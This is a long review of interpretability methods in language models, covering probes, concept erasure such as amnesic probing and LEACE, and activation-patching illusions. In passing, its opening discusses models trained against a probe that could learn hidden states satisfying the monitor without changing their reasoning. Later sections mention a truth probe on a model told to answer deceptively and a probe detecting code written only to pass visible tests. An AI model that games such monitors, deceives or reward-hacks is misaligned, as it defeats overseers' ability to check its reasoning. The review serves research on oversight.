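A probe's reading becomes harder to trust once a model has been trained to produce it. The model may learn hidden states that produce the desired reading without changing how it reaches its answers. The probe's score would rise whether or not that process changed, so checking for a change requires a different measurement.

Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, when they trained three models to write reasoning that matches their internal computation. The tasks were two-step factual questions, multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, and two-digit multiplication. For each answer, they used a linear probe to classify whether the model had used a particular strategy internally, and a separate check to classify whether the written reasoning reflected that strategy. They then rewarded the models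 when the two results matched, or fine-tuned them on answers where they did. Agreement, measured by F1 score, was between 0.45 and 0.76 before training and rose significantly in 25 of 27 combinations of model, task and training method.

The evaluation was repeated with a second tool for each task, and the two tools were checked for how often they gave the same result on the original models. For multiplication, the probe was compared with the behavioural test that supplied its labels.

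| Task | Second tool | Same verdict | Why the tools aren't fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | Tuned lens | 86–92% | Both read the hidden states of the same tokens |
| Misleading hints | Whether the model switched to the hinted answer | 93–96% | This behaviour supplied the probe's training labels |
| Multiplication | Attention to the intermediate results | 65–78% | The behavioural test was used to choose the attention heads |

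The two least independent measurements agree most often. Hong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this agreement shows only how well the probe reproduces its training labels. The agreement on two-step questions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe gave a positive result on only 11 to 21 percent of them. A tool that gave the same share of positive results at random would agree with the probe 67 to 80 percent of the time.

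Measurements with the second tools still showed improvements, but some were much smaller. When the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2 was fine-tuned on matching answers to two-step questions, its score rose by 0.24 when measured with the probe and by 0.07 with the tuned lens. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to the probe used in training, though the tuned lens may also be less sensitive.

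The strongest check is behavioural. To calculate 37 × 84, the models write the intermediate results 148 and 2,960, then add them to get 3,108. If a researcher changes 148 to 151, a model that adds the written numbers should answer 3,111, while a model that recalls the answer will still write 3,108. Among the multiplication problems where training had improved the match, such changes altered the output 29 percent of the time before training and 72 percent afterwards.

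The probe's training labels came from the same kind of test, so the two measurements are related. But the test can still rule out the possibility that the hidden states merely satisfied the probe, because such states would not make the model's sum follow a number the researcher had changed. On the other two tasks, comparable interventions had about the same effect before and after training, which fits the researchers' view that training on those tasks mainly changed what the models reported.

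The rise from 29 to 72 percent probably overstates the change, because the probe helped to select the problems. A model's answers vary between runs, so picking problems that moved in the desired direction would produce some increase even if training had no effect. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern, with smaller changes, across the whole test set, which avoids this selection.

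## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Models use only some of the properties that probes can read, and a probe's accuracy doesn't show which. To find out, researchers often delete the direction that the probe found and check whether the model gets worse at its task. This test is unreliable because the property usually remains readable from other directions. Deleting every direction that a linear probe can find is a better test, although the model may still recover the property in other ways.

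### Properties the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Some networks saw only sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help them choose an answer. Others trained on the same number of sentence pairs with mixed tenses. The researchers then trained probes to tell past from present tense in new sentences.

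The probes did about equally well on both kinds of network. In one recurrent design, accuracy was 82.8 percent for the network trained only on the past tense and 82.9 percent for the other, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Much of the information the probes read came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. Starting from random word vectors reduced the two figures to 63.1 and 63.8 percent, but the gap stayed small.

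Tense might still help a network understand a sentence indirectly, so the researchers also designed a task in which one property of the input was certainly irrelevant. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, which was always a or b. Half of the strings also contained a c at a random place after the first letter. A probe could detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller hidden states retained less information about it, so spare capacity may be part of the explanation.

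None of these networks was a transformer, but transformers also retain a great deal of information they may not need. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that a transformer's final hidden state almost always determines the entire input text.

### Amnesic probing

To test use more directly, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how well the model still predicted words. They did this with iterative nullspace projection, a method from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. For a property with two values, it works as follows:

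1. Train a linear probe for the property. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction w.
2. Remove that direction from every hidden state h, which leaves h′ = h − (h · w)w. The probe now gives the same output for every input.
3. Train a new probe on the altered hidden states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new probe does no better than always choosing the commonest label.

For a property with more than two values, each round removes several directions. Ravfogel and colleagues tested the method on word vectors that a linear classifier could perfectly separate into words with male and female associations. After 35 rounds, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3 percent, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 percent.

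Deleting many directions could harm BERT regardless of what they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions. The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, in percent. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94 percent of words correctly. This figure is high because the words were visible in its input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Commonest label | Directions deleted, of 768 | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
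|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could read phrase boundaries well above the rate of the most common label, but removing this information didn't hurt word prediction. Removing part of speech did far more damage than removing random directions. As a control, the researchers gave BERT the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained its output step. With a set of 12 tags, accuracy recovered fully, so losing part of speech was enough to explain the damage. When they repeated the test with grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to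 73.8 percent, which suggests that the deletion had removed other information too.

Elazar and colleagues also concluded that probe accuracy is unrelated to a property's importance, because the rank correlation between the two was close to zero. This evidence is weak because it covers only six properties, and raw accuracy is inflated for those with one dominant label, such as named entities. Subtracting the share of the most common label from each probe's accuracy raises the rank correlation to 0.77, though with six properties even that isn't statistically significant. Across the properties, the damage also always increases with the number of deleted directions. The researchers warn that these differences make it hard to say which property matters most.

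The kinds of error BERT made are more convincing, because they are what one would expect if it had relied on part of speech and could no longer do so. When the experiment hid the words to be predicted, removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy on conjunctions from 78.0 to 4.3 percent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. BERT more often put content words where grammatical words belonged, such as "rotate" in place of "and". At about 12,700 positions that called for determiners, conjunctions or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

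### Erasure in one step

Iterative nullspace projection often removes far more than it needs to. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that a linear probe trained with a standard loss can't beat a constant guess if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label. It also gives a formula for the smallest change that makes these averages equal. Erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT with this formula removes 17 directions. In the same experiment, iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a new probe could still do better than always guessing the most common tag.

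*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the amnesic probing experiments with LEACE and with mean projection, a simpler method that also uses averages. Both methods passed the controls for information loss, but iterative nullspace projection did not.

Because the formula changes a model's activations so little, researchers can apply it at every layer. Erasing part-of-speech information throughout the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so part of the damage in such experiments comes from the erasure method.

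Erasing part of speech with the new formula raised the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model's loss from 0.62 to 3.20 bits. A predictor that uses only the frequency of each token has a loss of 2.66. Losing part of speech alone should not make a model worse than that predictor, so even the new formula probably disrupted other computations.

### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many researchers delete only the single direction that their probe uses. Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, did this with an image classifier and a probe that estimated the distance to each part of a scene. Deleting that direction raised the probe's error by 49 to 165 percent, while deleting a random direction typically changed it by less than 1 percent.

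But Sanghavi measured the error with the same probe, so the result follows from the arithmetic. The probe's estimate is w · h + b. Deleting the direction w makes w · h′ zero, so the estimate is b for every part of every picture. This would happen in any network, whether or not it used distance. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so deleting it hardly changes the estimate. Sanghavi acknowledges in the paper's limitations that the experiment shows only that the probe depends on the direction.

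Measuring the model's own performance avoids this problem but leaves another. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that the test assumes the deletion has removed the property, which researchers can check by training a new probe on the altered hidden states. Jiang ran this refit check on small four-layer networks of five types, including transformers and Mamba, a recurrent alternative. The networks learned three tasks:

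- **Parity:** keep track of whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even.
- **Dyck:** report how many brackets are currently open.
- **S₃:** keep track of the order of three objects after a series of rearrangements.

In each case the probe read the quantity that the network was being trained to output. After the probe's direction was deleted from the first layer of a transformer trained on Dyck, a refitted probe still had an accuracy of 1.000. In the last layer of a Mamba network trained on Parity, accuracy went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of 60 trained networks, the refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original. For properties with several values, deleting all the directions the probe used made no difference either.

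A toy example explains how this can happen. Suppose a property y is either 0 or 1, and the hidden state stores it twice:

h = (y, y)

If a hidden state stores a property y twice, as h = (y, y), a probe that reads only the first number is perfectly accurate. Deleting that number leaves h′ = (0, y), and a new probe can read y equally well from the second. The network's performance collapses if its later layers read the first number, but doesn't change if they read the second. The network uses y in both cases, and y is still in the hidden state after the deletion. The size of the performance drop therefore doesn't show whether the network needed the property.

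Jiang found both patterns. Deleting one direction reduced the network's accuracy by close to a third on Dyck. For Parity and S₃, the main text reports losses of 0 to 4.9 percent, but an appendix reports average losses on Parity of 19 percent for Mamba and 32 percent for the transformer. The argument for refitting the probe holds whichever figures are right, because the property remained readable.

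A small drop in accuracy can also come from how the researcher calculates the direction. Researchers often rescale each number in the hidden state to the same variance before training a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale gives extra weight to numbers that hardly vary. In a larger, pretrained Mamba model, the resulting direction for Parity carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting it lowered accuracy by 0.02 percent, but this is not evidence about whether the model used parity.

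### What fuller erasure costs

Jiang then deleted successive probe directions with iterative nullspace projection and compared the damage with that from the same number of random directions. The measure is

relative drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

On Parity, where chance accuracy is 50 percent, a relative drop of 0.71 would lower a model's accuracy from 98 percent to about 64 percent. The table gives averages over four training runs, with layers numbered from 0.

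| Task and model | Layer | Directions deleted | Relative drop | Drop with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | 3 of 0–3 | 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Dyck, small transformer | 0 of 0–3 | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 9–11 of 0–11 | 140 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 22–23 of 0–23 | 255 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Dyck, Pythia-160M | 6–10 of 0–11 | 256 | 0.92 | 0.42 |

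Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on the tasks. On Parity, erasure caused relative drops of 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, whereas deleting one direction from Mamba had almost no effect. But a new probe fell to chance in only 4 of the 16 runs with these models, so the erasure was only partial in the other 12. The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity. On Dyck, the random control also did a lot of damage, because 256 directions are a third of the layer.

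The large drops on Parity are also less surprising because most of these tests took place at or near the last layer, where little computation remains besides the output layer. The output layer is normally linear, like a linear probe. If no linear probe can decode parity from the hidden state, the output layer probably can't either. These tests therefore mainly confirm that the answer must be linearly readable just before the model gives it.

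The Dyck result for the small transformer is stronger evidence that a network uses a property in its computation. Jiang deleted the directions after the first layer, so the three remaining layers could have computed the number of open brackets from the information that was left. They mostly failed to do so, although deleting 32 random directions did little harm to the network's performance.

One of the small Mamba networks gave the opposite result on Parity. After Jiang deleted 23 directions from its last layer, a refitted probe scored 0.514, about the same as guessing, but the network still solved the task perfectly well. Jiang takes this to mean that the model doesn't need the answer in a linearly readable form. But the output layer should need that form, so the refitted probe may have missed information the network could still use.

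### What linear erasure leaves behind

Changing a model's representations so that no linear probe can read a property can leave some information about it behind. Suppose singular nouns have the value 0 along some direction, while half of plural nouns have −1 and the other half have 1. The average is 0 for both groups, so an ordinary linear probe would give every noun the same probability of being plural. A network could still identify the plurals by checking whether the value differs from 0.

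Later layers of a language model can perform such nonlinear computations. When Elazar and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Jiang found that before erasure, nonlinear probes read the properties at most 0.75 points better than linear ones at the main layers, but nonlinear information may still have remained after erasure. A model that performs well after linear erasure may therefore still be using the property.

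The refit check also needs new data to show whether the erasure generalises. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that the LEACE formula guarantees a linear probe will do no better than chance on the examples used to calculate the erasure. Training and testing a probe on those examples therefore checks only that the formula was applied correctly.

Even a probe that fails on new data can hide information within groups. He and colleagues studied image-model representations of chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung are more likely to have a chest tube. Suppose 80 percent of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 20 percent of those without. Now suppose that erasure leaves this score:

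score = 1 if there is a tube, minus 5/3 if the lung has collapsed

The average score is −1/3 for patients with and without a tube, so a linear probe on the score can't do better than a constant guess. But among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube always score exactly 1 point higher, so anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell from the score who has a tube. In the real X-ray data, He and colleagues could also still detect chest tubes within each diagnosis after LEACE. A language model could get information like the diagnosis from another token, so a check that refits the probe should also test it within groups that the model might distinguish.

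### Is the best layer for reading where the work happens?

A model does not necessarily use what a probe can read. Each layer adds to the existing hidden state, so a result from layer 5 can remain readable up to the output even if no later layer uses it.

Jiang compared probe readings with the effects of deleting only the probe's single direction, at every layer of three pretrained models fine-tuned on Dyck. The drops are relative percentages.

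| Model | Layer with the best reading | Drop at that layer | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6 | 7 | 30.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8 | 9 | 21.2 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7 | 19 | 46.3 |

In all three, deletion did the most damage at an earlier layer than the one where the probe was most accurate. The exact layers are uncertain, however. For Pythia-410M, the standard deviation of the largest drop was 23.0, more than the drop itself. When a probe is almost perfect over many layers, which layer counts as best also depends on tiny differences. Elsewhere in the paper, Jiang avoids this problem by choosing the first layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. For Pythia-160M, that rule selects a layer between 6 and 10, depending on the run, close to the layer where deletion did the most damage.

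The contrast within Mamba is harder to dismiss. Between layers 19 and 23, the damage from deleting the probe's direction fell from 46.3 to 0.7 percent, while the probe's accuracy rose to 99.0 percent. Higher accuracy didn't mean that the model depended more on that direction. But by Jiang's own argument, a small effect from deleting one direction doesn't show that the model had stopped using the property. The comparison measures how fragile each layer is and can't show where the computation happens.

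More complete erasure doesn't settle which layers use a property either, because the result depends on the erasure method. In BERT with visible words, erasing part of speech did the most damage at layer 11 with LEACE and at layer 6 with iterative nullspace projection. Ordinary probes read part of speech best at layers earlier than 11. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, erasure had large effects around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only in the later layers.

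Other ways of locating information in a model can also disagree. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compares two interventions on GPT-J, a 28-layer model. The first, causal tracing, tests where the model stores a fact, such as the city the Space Needle is in. Researchers add noise to the name "Space Needle", copy in hidden states from a run without noise, and measure how much this restores the probability of "Seattle". The second changes the weights of one layer to make the model give a different answer.

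Hase and colleagues found almost no connection between where tracing finds a fact and where edits to it work best. Across 652 facts, the strength of the tracing effect explained only 1.6 percent of the variation in how well edits worked, while the choice of layer explained 94.7 percent. This may be partly because edits succeeded at almost every layer except the last, which left little for tracing to explain. However, the same pattern held with other models, datasets and editing methods. Evidence that a layer holds information therefore doesn't establish that it is the best place to change the model's behaviour. This result parallels Jiang's but doesn't replicate it, because neither tracing nor editing involves a trained probe.

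### When the cases change along the curve

A curve of probe accuracy can also mislead if the researcher chooses test cases based on the model's behaviour. In *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a small model to follow chains of relations, similar to finding "the employer of Anna's neighbour". Lam-Muir planned to probe the model at successive points in training, each time using only questions it still got wrong, to see whether its hidden states contained the right answer before it could give it.

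As the model learned, the questions it had mastered dropped out of the sample. Suppose there are 100 questions, and a probe finds the answer to 60 percent of the 50 easy ones and 20 percent of the 50 hard ones. Its overall accuracy is 40 percent. If the model then learns 40 of the easy questions, 10 easy and 50 hard ones remain, and the probe's overall accuracy falls to about 27 percent. The curve goes down even though the probe's accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed.

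Following the same questions throughout would solve the problem, but Lam-Muir found that too few stayed eligible. On average, only 54.6 percent of the eligible questions remained eligible at the next checkpoint, and none remained eligible throughout the training stage. The analysis required at least two questions for each of the 40 possible answers, and no two neighbouring checkpoints shared enough questions to meet that requirement. Lam-Muir therefore didn't calculate the curve, and leaves open whether the information grew during training.

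Curves of probe accuracy across layers can have the same flaw. If a researcher probes only the tokens whose logit-lens prediction has not yet settled at each layer, the samples from later layers will contain only tokens that settle late. Accuracy could then rise or fall because of the change in tokens rather than anything the layers do. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the tokens in advance and testing the same ones at every layer.

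## Does a successful intervention show which features do the work?

A successful intervention shows that changing part of a hidden state can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on that part. The intervention may also have altered other properties, or activated a pathway that the model doesn't usually use. A failed intervention is ambiguous too, because other parts of the model may have made up for the loss.

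### Completeness and selectivity

To test whether a model uses a property, an intervention must change that property fully (completeness) and leave other properties unchanged (selectivity). This selectivity is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's, which compares a probe's accuracy on real and random labels. If the intervention is incomplete, the model can still use the information that remains, as often happens when researchers delete only a probe's single direction. If the intervention is unselective, the model may fail because another property it needs was changed.

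Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both qualities in BERT, GPT-2 and three Pythia models on a task of choosing the right verb form. The target property determined the right form, and a second property should have had no effect on it. Validation probes, which were not used in the interventions, identified the two properties with 97.3 and 94.4 percent accuracy.

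Completeness is high if the validation probe's output for the target property ends up close to what the intervention aimed for. If the aim was to turn a singular into a plural, the probe should now be confident of a plural. Selectivity depends on the other property:

selectivity = 1 − (change in the probe's output) / (largest possible change)

Suppose the probe gave the second property a probability of 90 percent before the intervention and 72 percent after it. The largest possible change was 90 points, so selectivity is 1 − 18/90 = 0.8. Canby and colleagues combine completeness and selectivity into their harmonic mean, which they call reliability. With a completeness of 0.95, reliability would be 0.87. The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low, so an intervention that changes almost nothing gets a low reliability score even if its selectivity is high.

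For every method tested, stronger settings raised completeness but lowered selectivity. The table gives the best reliability that three of the six methods achieved in each model's last layer. The first method is the iterative nullspace projection used in amnesic probing.

| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative nullspace projection (linear, deletes the property) | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
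| AlterRep (linear, switches the property's value) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (nonlinear, switches the property's value) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Nonlinear methods were the most reliable in every model except BERT. These methods, which come from research on adversarial attacks, adjust a hidden state until a nonlinear probe's prediction changes. Such an adjustment might also change the validation probe's prediction without changing the information the model uses. Canby and colleagues got similar results with linear validation probes, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

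More complete interventions generally did more damage to the choice of verb. With the nonlinear methods, though, the damage peaked at settings stronger than the most reliable ones. At those stronger settings, completeness was nearly perfect but selectivity had dropped. Even a good selectivity score covers only the properties tested, and *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* tested only one. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for a newer method on Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M, although FGSM was more selective on one set of sentences.

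### A route the model doesn't normally take

An intervention can produce exactly the expected change in behaviour and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens with activation patching, which copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Researchers can copy all of a component's activations or only their position along one direction v, scaled to length 1:

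patched state = h + ((h′ − h) · v) v

Here h comes from the current input and h′ from the other one.

Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It converts x into three hidden numbers, (x, 0, x), and then computes

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third number carries the input to the output. The first also varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

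Suppose the current input is 1 and the other is 5, which gives the hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching the third number gives (1, 0, 5), and the output becomes 5, as it should. Now patch along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the disconnected and dormant numbers:

1. The difference between the states is (4, 0, 4), and its position along v is 4/√2.
2. Multiplying this by v gives an edit of (2, 2, 0).
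3. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

The output is again 5, but the number that normally carries the input is still 1. The variation in the first number has pushed the second away from 0, which never happens in an ordinary run. Limiting the size of the edit wouldn't prevent this, because an edit of this kind is never longer than the natural difference between the two states (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026). In the example, the edit's length is about 2.8 and the natural difference is about 5.7.

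Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and break off just as John hands something over. The model should complete them with the other name, "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model tracks which name came first, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this. That MLP has 3,072 internal activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. The researchers trained one direction in the MLP and another in the hidden state after layer 8 so that patching would make the model predict the wrong name. In the table, a 100 percent reduction would remove the model's preference for the right name entirely.

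| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

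Patching one direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, while patching the whole MLP, including that direction, slightly strengthened it. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without its disconnected part. The direction in the hidden state kept most of its effect, and other experiments supported the claim that it really carries the names' order. But *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that patching this direction also has a larger effect than patching the whole state, so this pattern is a warning sign of an illusion rather than proof of one.

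Dormant routes may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts successfully in layers where causal tracing didn't locate those facts. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction in an MLP is roughly equivalent to a simple edit of its weights. Such an edit could work by activating a dormant route, even if the layer doesn't store the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that these effects are facts about how networks represent information, and that a good method should find them. Several of these researchers had developed the method Makelov and colleagues used to train the directions.

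They also consider the experimental evidence weak. The direction in the MLP changed only 4.2 percent of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a task, so one can matter without changing the answer by itself. On average, GPT-2 favours the right name by odds of about 33 to 1. A 46.7 percent reduction in the log odds would lower this to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial shift even though the answer stays the same. The reply's criticism of a second experiment, on factual recall, is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction in that experiment on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may not work for any other facts.

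Wu and colleagues also apply the test for illusions to the tiny network's third number, which everyone agrees is the right direction. Removing the disconnected part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the correct direction seems to fail the test. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the misleading direction, which is closer to 5. However, Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the direction that remains, which means rescaling the vector to length 1. Both directions then give an output of 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the shortfall worse, but in this example rescaling removes the shortfall. Neither version of the test can identify the correct direction in this network.

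Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their example are partly arbitrary, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the misleading direction the one that carries the input. They think the distinction is meaningful in GPT-2, because such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components.

Both groups agree on the main measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment, patching the trained direction in the hidden state changed about 70 percent of answers, and patching it in the MLP changed 4 percent. The two groups disagree about what an intervention should establish. A dormant route is a real finding about what the network could compute, but patching the whole MLP is better evidence of whether GPT-2 uses this MLP to track the order of the names, because it inserts only activations that the MLP produces in an ordinary run.

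### When a used feature looks unused

The opposite error occurs when a model has more than one way to produce the same behaviour. Suppose two features each mark a noun as plural, and either is enough to make the model write "are". Deleting either one alone leaves the verb unchanged, so an experimenter would have to delete both to see that the model uses them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and describes it as the main reason causal experiments can support several incompatible explanations.

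A related problem is compensation, in which a backup component becomes active only after the intervention. The deleted component then looks unnecessary, even though the model used it in the ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues that found such backups in large language models, a phenomenon known as the hydra effect.

To prevent compensation, a researcher can hold later components at their values from a run without the deletion, then measure the deletion's direct effect. To detect overdetermination, the researcher has to delete features in combination. The number of tests grows quickly, since 100 features form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Finding no effect from deleting a single feature is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it.

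### Splitting a truth probe into features

Even when deleting a probe's direction changes a model's behaviour, the direction may combine features that the model uses with others that it doesn't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Solinsky and Pakhomov used on Pythia. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of learned directions:

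h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄

Each dᵢ is the direction of one feature, and fᵢ is how active that feature is. Training keeps most activations at zero for any given text, which is meant to make each feature represent one recognisable concept.

The researchers studied a probe that separates true from false statements at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, with an AUROC of 0.98. The model had been told to answer deceptively, and it replied to each statement with "True" or "False". They ranked the 16,384 features in two ways:

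- **Probe weight:** how closely the feature's direction aligns with the probe's direction.
- **Output sensitivity:** how much a tiny change in the feature's activation would change the model's preference between "True" and "False", on average and ignoring the sign.

The two rankings had 12 of their top 100 features in common, compared with 0.61 expected by chance (100 × 100 / 16,384). That is about 20 times the chance level, but 88 of the probe's top 100 features are missing from the other list.

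Tiwari and colleagues then deleted sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped. Deleting features near the top of both rankings ("shared" features) flipped 13 percent of answers with 16 features and 27 percent with 54. Deleting equally large sets of "probe-only" features flipped about 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped 1 percent. In a stricter test, the researchers derived the probe and the rankings from half of the 1,600 statements and deleted features on the other half. The gap was much smaller in this test, with shared features flipping 12.2 percent of answers and probe-only features 8.5 percent.

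The random control is easy to beat because most features are inactive on any given statement, and deleting an inactive feature changes nothing. A better control would delete random features that are as active as the shared ones.

The direction of the flips also needs a baseline. In one test, a model answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements and "False" to the other 90. Deleting shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. The researchers take the imbalance as a sign that these features control the output. But if both answers were equally likely to flip, about 80 of the 90 flips would still have been from "True" to "False", so most of the imbalance comes from how often the model originally answered "True". The shared features might therefore encode a preference for the word "True" rather than a judgement about the statement.

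### Was the shared features' advantage built in?

Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the preference between "True" and "False", then judged them by whether that preference reversed. The comparison therefore somewhat favors the shared features over probe-only features by design. Testing on new statements doesn't remove this advantage, because the selection and the test still involve the same output.

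Comparing other ways of choosing 16 features gives an idea of how much this matters. The table shows averages over five random seeds.

| How the researchers chose the features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's score, including activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings (shared) | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Probe weight alone | 6.1% | 0.16 |
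| Output sensitivity alone | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Selecting features for output sensitivity alone did not work well. The most sensitive features flipped slightly fewer answers than the features with the highest probe weights, so the shared features' advantage must come from something more than this ranking.

The researchers selected the most effective features without using the model's answers. They trained a filter to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible, taking into account how active each one was. Deleting the filter's top 16 features flipped 17.6 percent of answers, almost as many as deleting the probe's whole direction (18.1 percent). In this case the probe did lead to features that influence the model's behaviour, so Tiwari and colleagues limit their negative conclusion to rankings by probe weight alone. Inactivity can't fully explain why ranking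 by probe weight did poorly, because its top 16 features made up 13.9 percent of the hidden state's length, compared with 5.7 percent for the shared features.

The low score for output sensitivity doesn't settle whether there is a built-in advantage, because that ranking also ignores activation. In the tiny copying network, the output is twice as sensitive to the second number as to the third, but the second is always 0, so deleting it has no effect. A fairer test would rank features by sensitivity times activation, without using the probe, and check whether the top-ranked features flip as many answers as the shared ones.

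This kind of analysis also depends on whether the features capture the signal the probe uses. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on another probe, which detects code written to pass only the visible tests. The sparse autoencoder's approximation of the hidden states preserved 26 percent of that probe's signal. Deleting features changed about a third of the probe's classifications on the approximation but almost none on the real hidden states.

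### Predicting what an intervention will do

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, studied a selection rule close to the missing one. They predict an intervention's effect from the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the hidden state:

predicted effect = average of (edit · gradient)

For a deletion, the edit is the feature's direction multiplied by minus its activation, so an inactive feature has a predicted effect of zero.

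They prove that activations and outputs from ordinary runs don't generally determine this effect. For example, a hidden state might store the same number twice while the output depends on only one copy. The two copies never differ in ordinary runs, so data from those runs can't show which one the output depends on, but the gradient can.

The researchers compared the two kinds of prediction on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1. When deleting a single feature had an effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 percent for a linear probe. The probe scored below the 50 percent expected from random guessing partly because a prediction of no change counts as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no change when a feature was active only at earlier tokens.

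In every combination of model and task, features chosen by their predicted effect also had larger effects when deleted on new prompts than features chosen by correlation or probe weight. Selecting features for their influence on the output therefore gives them an advantage when the calculation includes activation. This makes it more likely that part of the shared features' lead over probe-only features came from how they were selected, although it doesn't show how large that part was.

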